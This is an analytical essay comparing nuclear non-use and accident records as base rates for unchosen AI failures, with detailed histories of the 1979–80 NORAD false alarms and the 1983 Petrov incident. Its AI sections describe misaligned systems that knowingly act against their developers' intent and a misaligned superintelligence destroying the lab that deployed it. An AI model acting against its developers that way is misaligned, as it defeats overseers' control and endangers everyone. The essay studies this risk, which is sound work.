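# Nuclear accidents and near-misses as a base rate for AI failures that nobody chooses

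## What are the two nuclear records, and what is an unchosen failure?

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one can destroy a city. The United States built the first during the Second World War and dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used one in war since, though nine states now have them. Over the same eight decades, warning systems have given false alarms of attack, aircraft have crashed with nuclear bombs on board, and armed forces have lost weapons that they never recovered.

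According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and government officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in every intellectual field. One common version of the comparison is reassuring. States have held a ruinous technology for eighty years without a second nuclear war, so perhaps they can hold another. But much of the worry about AI concerns disasters that no person wants, and for those it is far from obvious that eight decades without a nuclear attack is the right history to consult. The accidents might be. (Whether to put AI into nuclear command systems is a separate question.)

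### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster who has no good theory of a new case can group it with past cases and count how often the outcome of interest occurred. The group is the reference class, and the frequency, per year or per opportunity, is the base rate.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) illustrates the method with road deaths. Traffic crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year in a world of 7.6 billion, so the average person has roughly a one-in-6,000 chance of dying that way each year. The reference class is everyone alive. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure understates the risk for a motorcycle courier and overstates it for someone who lives on an island without cars, because everyone alive is the wrong reference class for them. Every case belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data do not determine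 which group to use.

The choice of reference class matters more over long periods, because small yearly rates add up. If events arrive independently at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A rate of 0.01 gives about a 1% chance in one year, 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. A reference class with a rate ten times lower gives about 10% over a century.

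### Four routes to a nuclear explosion or war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses leaders' beliefs and orders to classify the ways a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could start. It treats accidental and unauthorised launches as one route, since in both a weapon goes off "without direction from leaders". Baum and colleagues separate the two, which gives four routes and is necessary for knowing who made a choice.

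| Route | What happens | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | A state decides to attack first, on accurate information | Its leaders, who know they are starting a nuclear war |
| Inadvertent war | A state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack | Its leaders, who choose to fire but think the war has already begun |
| Accidental detonation or launch | Safeguards fail, and a weapon explodes or flies without anyone having ordered it | Nobody |
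| Unauthorised use | Someone with access uses a weapon against the will of the state that owns it | That person or group, and not the state |

Inadvertent war is hard to classify as chosen or unchosen, because a leader would deliberately give the order to fire but nobody would have wanted the war. The United States and the Soviet Union both built systems to detect an attack and respond before it landed, a practice known as launch on warning. According to Barrett and colleagues, leaders might have half an hour to decide how to respond when the apparent attack comes from missiles on another continent, and effectively no time when it comes from a submarine close to the coast. If operators cannot explain a false alarm before that time runs out, a leader has to decide based on bad information.

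Analysts disagree about how to classify a launch set off by a false alarm. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, rejects the usual split between deliberate and inadvertent use because firing on a false alarm "blurs lines of intentionality". Wan's four categories are doctrinal use (what a state's declared policy allows for), escalatory use (a crisis or a conventional war that turns nuclear), unauthorised use, and accidental use, which includes launches set off by false alarms. The same launch is therefore a leader's mistaken choice in the first scheme and an accident in Wan's.

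The routes also overlap. An accidental explosion is not a war by the definition that Baum and colleagues use, which requires one state to attack another. But a state might mistake an accidental explosion on its soil for an attack and fire back, starting an inadvertent war. Governments can also deliberately raise the risk of a launch to put pressure on one another, without choosing to launch. Barrett and colleagues point out that in this practice, called brinkmanship, a state intentionally manipulates the risk of launches that would otherwise be accidental or inadvertent.

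### The non-use record

The non-use record is the absence of any nuclear attack in war since August 1945. It is impressive because nuclear-armed states have fought wars in that time, including in Korea, in the Falklands and, in 1999, on both sides of a war between India and Pakistan. The standard explanation is deterrence, in which the threat of retaliation outweighs what a state could gain by attacking. The record is hard to turn into a rate, however. Counting 1945 itself, Baum and colleagues get one nuclear war in 72 years, but they give reasons to distrust this figure. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate. The danger varies with politics, so an average over decades may not fit any particular year. Several incidents might have led to war but did not. A large enough second war would also have left few people to calculate a rate. Conditions are still changing,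 and Wan's 2026 overview, *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, describes advances in cyber, space and AI capabilities that make escalation harder to predict.

### The accident record

The accident record consists of the known false alarms, near-launches, weapon accidents and lost weapons of the nuclear age. Its size depends heavily on what is counted. The US Defense Department's official 1981 list has 32 accidents with weapons, which the military calls "broken arrows", but details of hundreds more have come out since the Cold War, according to *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn, 2022). Counts of false alarms vary even more. Barrett and colleagues give yearly figures for US warning systems from 1977 to 1983, which add up to 999 alarms that led operators to confer at the lowest level and about six that reached the next level. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents of all kinds, including wars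 and crises, and expect that they found more of the American ones because the United States is relatively open about its history. All of these are events that might have led to a disaster. As of 2018 no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, so this record, too, has a count of zero for the final outcome, and a forecaster who wants a rate of disasters from it must also estimate how often such events would lead to one.

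### Unchosen AI failure

An unchosen AI failure occurs when an AI system causes serious harm that no person or organisation intended. The term covers misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not want, but not misuse, where a person wants the harm.

Published taxonomies of AI risk make a similar distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts misalignment among harms that occur "despite good human intentions" and adds systemic harms, which no single actor intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four categories of risk, and only misuse requires someone who intends harm.

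### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for forecasting from the accidents goes as follows.

1. The AI failures at issue are ones that nobody chooses.
2. The non-use record mainly measures restraint in deliberate use.
3. The accident record measures failures that nobody chose.
4. A base rate should come from cases that share the mechanism of the thing forecast.
5. So the accident record is the better base rate.

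Each of the four premises has its critics, and the step to the conclusion is open to question as well.

Critics of the first premise doubt that harm divides cleanly into the chosen and the unchosen. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence or cyber conflict, which is neither misuse nor a system failure. Negligence is also hard to classify, because a company that releases a system after ignoring warnings chooses to risk harm without choosing the harm itself. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as putting a substantial share of the danger, perhaps most of it, in this middle ground. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responds in the same discussion that calling something an accident does not absolve anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX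 crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

Whether "nobody" chooses a failure depends on whether the AI counts. In the DeepMind scheme, a misaligned system takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend, and the scheme lists the AI itself as the adversary. No person chooses the harm, but the system arguably does. If so, the nearest nuclear parallel would be unauthorised use, in which an insider turns their access against the owner, and a switch that fails in a crashed bomber would be a poor guide.

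The second premise depends on the word "mainly", which has some support in the history of strategy. According to Barrett and colleagues, strategy aimed primarily at preventing intentional attack through deterrence, with separate measures against accidents. But an inadvertent war would also have broken the non-use record. The zero therefore covers every false alarm that people recognised in time as well as every attack that leaders decided against, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

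The problem Wan raised counts against the third premise. If a leader who fires on a false alarm makes a choice, then the false alarms, which are a large part of the accident record, are not purely a record of things nobody chose, because in each one someone might have made a terrible choice and did not. States also choose how much risk of an accident to accept. Baum and colleagues note that keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice supposedly strengthens deterrence but raises the chance of an accidental launch, and governments have kept them ready anyway. A defender of the argument could accept all this and say that it strengthens the analogy to AI, since AI companies also accept some risk of accidents in return for what they gain.

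The fourth premise belongs to one side of an older dispute about forecasting by analogy. Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) argues against reasoning from resemblance, because two things that share one property need not share any other. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that he had looked for deeper causes behind his own historical comparisons, yet Yudkowsky kept calling them surface similarities. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can dismiss an inconvenient comparison as superficial, and that forecasts built from the details of a case usually do worse than simple counting because the details leave so much room for bias. A third proposed a statistical test called exchangeability, which roughly requires that a forecaster could swap the old cases and the new one without changing any of the probabilities. That commenter doubted that rare and complicated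 events ever pass the test, but saw no better justification for reasoning from their details.

Requiring a shared mechanism makes the conclusion harder to support, though it sounds like a fair compromise between these positions. Premises 1 and 3 establish only that nuclear accidents and the AI failures in question both lack a person who wanted the result, and a shared lack of motive is not a shared mechanism. A faulty computer chip in a warning centre and an AI system that has learned the wrong goal may fail in quite different ways, so the argument needs another reason to group them together. The conclusion is also only comparative, so the accident record could be a better base rate than the non-use record and still be a bad one.

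## Why would deterrence prevent attacks but not accidents?

The second premise is that the record of non-use mainly measures restraint in deliberate use. The best support for it is that deterrence relies on threats, which work only by influencing what somebody decides to do.

### How a threat changes a decision

Suppose a state would gain B from a nuclear attack, expects retaliation with probability p, and would lose C if retaliation came. It gains nothing by staying at peace. A state that weighs its options this way attacks only if B is greater than pC. Its rival can do little about B, but it can deter the attack by making pC exceed B. It can raise C by building weapons that would survive the attack, and it can raise p by convincing the attacker that it would use them.

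The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this theory. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing its expectations. A threat can deter the other party only if that party hears it, believes it, cares about the threatened harm and controls its own actions. Schelling remarks that threats often fail on madmen and small children. The other party must also expect better treatment if it complies, since an enemy that expects destruction either way has no reason to hold back.

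In 1956, for example, Western governments stayed out when Soviet troops put down the uprising in Hungary, though they did not think the Soviet Union was the stronger side or would suffer less in a war. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary seem not worth the risk. In the notation above, pC was larger than B.

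The chance that a worn switch inside a bomb will fail depends on its design, its age and how crews have handled it. Making retaliation more likely or more severe would not make the switch more reliable. The threat can still have an indirect effect, because the people who build and maintain the bomb may fear what an accidental explosion would set off and spend more on safeguards. But even if they are very afraid, they can still overlook the fault.

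Unauthorised use falls between attacks and accidents. An insider who misuses a weapon makes a decision, so a threat could in principle deter them, but a threat against their country works only if they care what happens to it.

### Superiority and loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, applied this reasoning to new military technology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He writes that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence".

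The United States seeks technological superiority partly because it strengthens deterrence. Danzig accepts this justification but expects the same effort to make accidents more likely. New systems are complex and opaque, so even their designers cannot foresee every way they might fail or interact. Rivals also tend to copy them quickly, and may have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. This copying increases the number of dangerous systems and the number of possible interactions between them. A country could therefore stay ahead and deter every attack but still suffer more accidents than before.

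A government threatens its opponent to deter an attack, but it has reason to help that opponent avoid accidents, since a pathogen or an AI system that one country releases by mistake can harm another. Danzig recommends shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, he cited Cold War arms control as a model for planning with potential opponents for the risks of a mistake. He thought nuclear weapons were the easier case, because they cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change their own controlling code.

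Danzig's argument supports the view that deterrence does less to prevent accidents than attacks, but not any estimate of how much less. He concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. His list of ways to lose control also includes sabotage, which is deliberate, so threats might deter it.

### Does mutual ruin restrain AI developers?

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither can gain by striking first. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who defended the word "accident" in the dispute about negligence, doubts that misalignment has any counterpart to this. He sees misalignment as an accident risk, while states build nuclear weapons to threaten one another. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interviewer asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety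 failures. Shah was sceptical, and said that nuclear deterrence requires a threat to hurt the other side, whereas with AI "if the destruction happens, that affects you too".

A reader found this puzzling. Under mutual assured destruction, the United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would destroy it in return, and a laboratory would refrain from releasing a misaligned superintelligence because the system would destroy the laboratory too. If the same fear restrains both, the reader argued, people should take reassurance about AI from the nuclear case only as far as they think states handled nuclear weapons safely.

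Shah replied that he had explained himself badly, and that the difference lay in what happens when only one side deploys.

| Who deploys | Nuclear weapons | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Both survive | Both survive |
| One side only | The other side is destroyed | Both are destroyed |
| Both sides | Both are destroyed | Both are destroyed |

States have a reason to race for nuclear weapons because a state that alone has them can use them without being harmed. In Shah's account, the race then leads to strategies of mutual destruction. Misaligned AI offers no such advantage, so the nuclear race is poor evidence that developers will race towards it. One reader accepted this difference but still thought the nuclear case showed states running grave risks for strategic reasons. Shah agreed, but added that most such cases involve an advantage for the side that deploys alone.

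The table assumes that everyone knows the AI is misaligned. A developer will usually have to guess. Suppose that it puts the chance of misalignment at q, expects to gain G if the system is sound, and would lose L if it is not. It will deploy if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. The prospect of ruin makes L enormous, which is a strong reason for caution and needs no rival to enforce it. But if the true chance of misalignment is one in ten and the developer believes it is one in a million, even an enormous L may not stop it. The reader was therefore right that mutual ruin restrains both nuclear states and AI developers. It restrains both from doing what they know to be ruinous, and an unchosen failure usually begins with somebody who does not know. (Competition between developers could make this worse by raising the value of G.)

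### Readiness and accidents

Deterrence can also cause accidents. A threat to retaliate is believable only if the weapons would survive a surprise attack and fire soon enough, and keeping them ready to do both is dangerous.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan explains that American political leaders wanted forces that could always destroy many kinds of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States, and that would never have a serious accident. Sagan thinks they were asking the military to do the impossible.

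For much of the Cold War, American bombers stood armed and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Before the United States had many missiles, it also kept bombers in the air, where they were harder for an enemy to destroy. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review of Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, these measures required crews to move bombs and keep them ready to fire, which raised the risk of an accident.

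Readiness to launch on warning creates a different danger. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, describes the intense time pressure to respond before an attack destroys most of the country's nuclear forces, its command system and even the president. Haste can also lower the standard of evidence. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia would require signs of an attack from both satellites and radar before considering a launch in calm periods, but would accept either in a crisis. Relying on one kind of sensor saves time but lets more false alarms through.

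Defenders of high readiness think the danger is worth accepting. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an enemy would need more than 500 warheads to destroy America's 450 missile silos and their control centres, and that any attack that failed to destroy them could bring retaliation within 30 minutes. If the United States took its land-based missiles off alert and stored its submarine warheads separately, an enemy with ready forces could easily destroy the three strategic bomber bases.

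Both sides of this debate could be right. Greater readiness lowers the risk of attack but raises the risk of accidents and mistaken launches. The sum of these risks is lowest at the level of readiness where a small increase would add as much accident risk as it removed attack risk, and there is no reason to expect the accident risk to be zero at that level. Some of the accidents in the nuclear record therefore result from keeping weapons ready for deterrence, and a technology that nobody has to keep ready for retaliation would not have accidents from that source.

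### Choosing to run an unchosen risk

In brinkmanship, governments use the risk of losing control as a threat. A leader who threatens all-out nuclear war over a modest dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The leader creates a situation in which war might break out whether or not anyone chooses it, and leaves it to the opponent to end the danger by backing down.

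Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Two climbers are roped together, and one frightens the other by moving to where either might slip. In a more mechanical version, a government sets up a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on the wrong number. The government cannot switch it off until the opponent complies.

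In Schelling's model, such a threat is worth making only if the risk it creates falls between two limits. Let π be the chance of disaster if the opponent defies the threat. The opponent gains 1 by defying it safely and loses X in a disaster, so it complies when πX is greater than 1 − π, which means π must be above 1/(1 + X). The threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies without a disaster and loses Y in a disaster. Because the danger begins with the threat, there is a chance of disaster, απ, even if the opponent complies. The threat is therefore worth making only if (1 − απ) − απY is above zero, which means π must be below 1/(α(1 + Y)).

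For example, if X and Y are both 99 and α is 0.1, π must lie between 1% and 10%. A smaller risk would not frighten the opponent enough, and a larger one would be too dangerous for the threatener. If α were 1, so that complying did not reduce the danger, no value of π would work.

A government that practices brinkmanship chooses the risk and leaves the outcome to chance. This makes the record of attacks hard to separate from the record of accidents, because the possibility of an accident is part of what deters. Nye (2023) argues in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that deterrence in general needs some prospect of use, whether deliberate or accidental, so a state cannot make its weapons perfectly safe from use and still frighten anyone with them. According to a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Schelling's strategy of brinkmanship assumes that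 inadvertent war is a strong possibility. If such wars hardly ever happen, a well-informed opponent has little reason to fear the strategy.

### A false alarm still needs a decision

Deterrence can help prevent inadvertent war because leaders are rarely certain that an alarm is real. A leader who was sure that enemy missiles were already on their way would have no reason to fear provoking an attack. But if the alarm is false, launching will start the war and bring about the retaliation that the leader hoped to avoid. A leader who doubts the alarm therefore still has some reason to fear retaliation, as well as an ordinary reluctance to kill millions of people.

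A country whose weapons would survive an attack can also wait before retaliating. Barrett and colleagues account for this by assuming some chance that leaders would ride out an apparent attack and rely on their surviving forces. That chance is among the assumptions that most affect their estimate of the risk.

So restraint protects against false alarms as well as the temptation to attack, and the second premise is too simple if it assumes that restraint can never prevent an unintended nuclear war. Restraint doesn't help when a bomb falls from a damaged aircraft, because nobody gets a chance to hesitate between the fault and the explosion.

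### What 81 years without an event can establish

The two records also share a final outcome. Count only events that end in a nuclear explosion, leaving out tests and other planned explosions outside war. Let the yearly rates of deliberate attack, inadvertent war, accident and unauthorised use be λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₄. If the events arrive independently, the rates add up, a property that Barrett and colleagues use to combine different kinds of false alarm:

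λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄

Since August 1945 the count for all four together has been zero. At a constant total rate λ, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance at 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

With T at 81 years, the upper limit is about 3.7% a year. Any higher rate would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one event by now. The limit applies to the sum of the four rates, and because no rate can be negative, none of them can exceed it either. The non-use record, together with the absence of accidental explosions, is therefore evidence about accidents. If bombs exploded by accident at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without an accidental explosion would be about 0.03%.

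But 3.7% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. At a total rate of 1% a year, the chance of 81 quiet years would be 44%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate for inadvertent war, about 2% a year, is also below the limit. It would take 300 quiet years to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, used the same statistics to answer the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who had called 64 years without a war between nuclear states a striking achievement. In *How confident should a nuclear optimist be*, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hellman replied that at 95% confidence those 64 years justified looking no more than 21 years ahead. That figure is 64 divided by 3, which is the average wait for a war at the highest rate consistent with the record. He compared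 the optimists to the NASA managers who took the space shuttle's earlier successes as proof that Challenger's last flight would be safe. By the same method, the 24 successful shuttle flights before it are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in eight.

The ceiling also doesn't show how the risk divides between attacks and accidents. A world with a 0.9% yearly risk of attack and a 0.1% yearly risk of accident has the same chance of going 81 years without either as a world with those two figures reversed. The case that deterrence explains the zero has to rest on how deterrence works, because the count would be the same if attacks had been unlikely even without deterrence.

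Nye objects to treating nuclear risk like a series of coin flips. He argues that leaders learn, and that the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963. He allows that the coin-flip model may fit purely accidental war better, though he thinks such wars are rare. The bound still holds if the risk changes from year to year, since the same calculation then limits the sum of the yearly rates to about 3 over the whole period, an average of 3.7% a year. A few bad years could account for much of that total. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If he was right, that crisis alone accounted for 0.4 to 0.7 of the 3. However, an average over 81 years is weak evidence about the risk next year.

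A forecaster also needs a lower limit to show that the risk is not negligible. In a 2021 discussion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman rejected a risk of one in a million per year as too low. It would mean that deterrence could last for about a million years, which he thought far too optimistic given the history of near-misses. A count of zero cannot supply a lower limit, because the rate that fits it best is zero, so any evidence for one has to come from the false alarms and accidents.

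## How did false alarms and near-launches begin, and what stopped them?

Many of the known false alarms came from the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union built to detect a missile attack. The danger of each alarm depended on how many more steps a launch would have required.

### How a warning reaches a president

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate a run of false alarms, and much of what the public knows about the American warning system comes from their report. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can produce a similar glow, but they usually won't also look like a missile on radar.

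Suppose each kind of sensor gave a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand. If their errors were unrelated, both would give false alarms in the same hour only once in a million hours. This advantage disappears if one fault can affect both sensors, or if the fault is in the equipment that combines and relays their data.

In 1980 the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their readings directly to all four posts, so officers could compare NORAD's results with what those sensors had detected.

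If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone call, the missile display conference. They held more than a thousand of these a year, nearly all for routine reasons. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help the forces survive an attack. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president and which nobody had ever called as of October 1980.

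All of this had to happen in the half hour or less before the missiles landed. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older northern radars about 15. The system for detecting launches from submarines off the coast could give three to seven. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

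At the first sign of attack, SAC's duty controller could act without waiting for a conference and send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, since bombers still on the ground would be destroyed. Crews ran to their planes in several of these incidents, but sending them on an attack would have required many more steps and decisions by senior leaders.

Even an alarm that got no further than a threat assessment conference could be frightening. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that a radar had apparently detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call made him wonder how to spend the four or five minutes he had left. The radar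 had picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

### Test data on a live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulation got into the live warning system, and NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines.

One false alarm at NORAD began when a simulated attack, run to test its computers, somehow moved to the regular warning display. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that later tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The usual account blames a person for loading the wrong tape. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes a technician mistakenly inserting a training tape into a NORAD computer, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

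The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to a secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working, and had detected none of the 200 missiles on NORAD's display. The officers in the conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, so they didn't need to bring in the president.

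Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Wright says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says both forces went on full alert. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US Space Force base, adds that commanders told the president and that Soviet forces raised their readiness in response. But Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no US nuclear force increased its alert.

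Brown had a reason to make the incident sound less serious, since he was responsible for the system. But he wrote within two weeks of the alarm, with access to the people involved, and getting such a basic fact wrong in a secret memo to the president would have been risky. The complaint that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent to Carter also counts against Smith's version. Brezhnev wrote that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and he was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

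Brown thought the system had worked as designed because people and redundant sensors had caught the error. But NORAD officials had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, which their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

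### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

A test site could not prevent the next false alarms, which came from a fault in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

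In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) pieced together a timeline from declassified documents that disagree on some details. At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch, the display cleared, and the crews switched off the engines but stayed on board. SAC's display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Displays at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles from submarines and, a little later, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

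Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between posts.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference at 2:39, and NORAD judged the data false a minute later. The duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, because nobody needed a higher-level conference to end an alarm that everyone already disbelieved. The higher-level conference also set off new precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after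 the first false reading.

NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers returned on 6 June. SAC sent its crews to their planes again, although everyone now knew the system was producing errors. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, puts the alarm below that level.

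Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments may concern different things, since a premature reaction could mean bombers taking off unnecessarily, which would be far short of a nuclear launch but might alarm Soviet officers watching them. When journalists asked whether the two sides' alerts could set each other off, an American defence official would not promise that they couldn't.

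The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that human safeguards would have worked as well in worse circumstances. If the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis with Moscow, officers might have believed the warning more quickly and launched the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake, and asked whether officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come just before it.

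The most famous story from these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

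The National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which also points to the November alarm. Kimball, who revised his article in 2020 to use newly declassified documents, places them on 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at the right time of night and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls. Officers had dismissed the November alarm within six minutes. But Kimball still gives test software as the cause, which doesn't fit the June alarm. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have combined two events.

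Afterwards NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. SAC's duty officers were told that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered that forces not move unless direct sensor data confirmed a threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

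### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

American officers could dismiss these alarms quickly because they had working sensors that contradicted NORAD's display. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he mostly worked on improving the system's software and took regular shifts in the bunker to keep track of how it performed.

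Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders also feared that a NATO exercise planned for the autumn might be cover for an invasion.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the satellites worked and what probably went wrong. The older Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to respond. The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself. Nine of them took turns watching the American missile fields from long, elliptical orbits. They viewed the fields at a very shallow angle, so the light reaching them crossed a lot of air. The designers expected the air to absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the earth but leave a rocket's much brighter flame visible.

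That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres above the earth. From its position, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, was in line with the sun. There were probably high clouds over the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox these could have acted like mirrors and reflected it straight at the satellite. Because the clouds were high, the light would also have passed through less of the air that normally absorbs it. The satellite's sensors could then have registered the reflections as rocket flames.

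Forden and colleagues present this as a guess based on their analysis, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. The following year it apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not reflect off the clouds into both satellites at once.

A siren sounded in the bunker, and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning's reliability as high, as Korducki (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. As light reflected off more clouds, the computer reported more launches, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov decided the alarm was false.

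His main reason was the number of missiles. His superiors had repeatedly told him that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also mentioned that the ground radars had detected nothing. The system was also new, and he believed the authorities had rushed it into service with flaws.

The fact that the radars detected no missiles was probably weaker evidence against an attack than it sounds. They could detect a missile only in the last 15 minutes of its half-hour flight, so they would have shown nothing during roughly the first half of a real attack. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had ten minutes to decide, and that time would have run out before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

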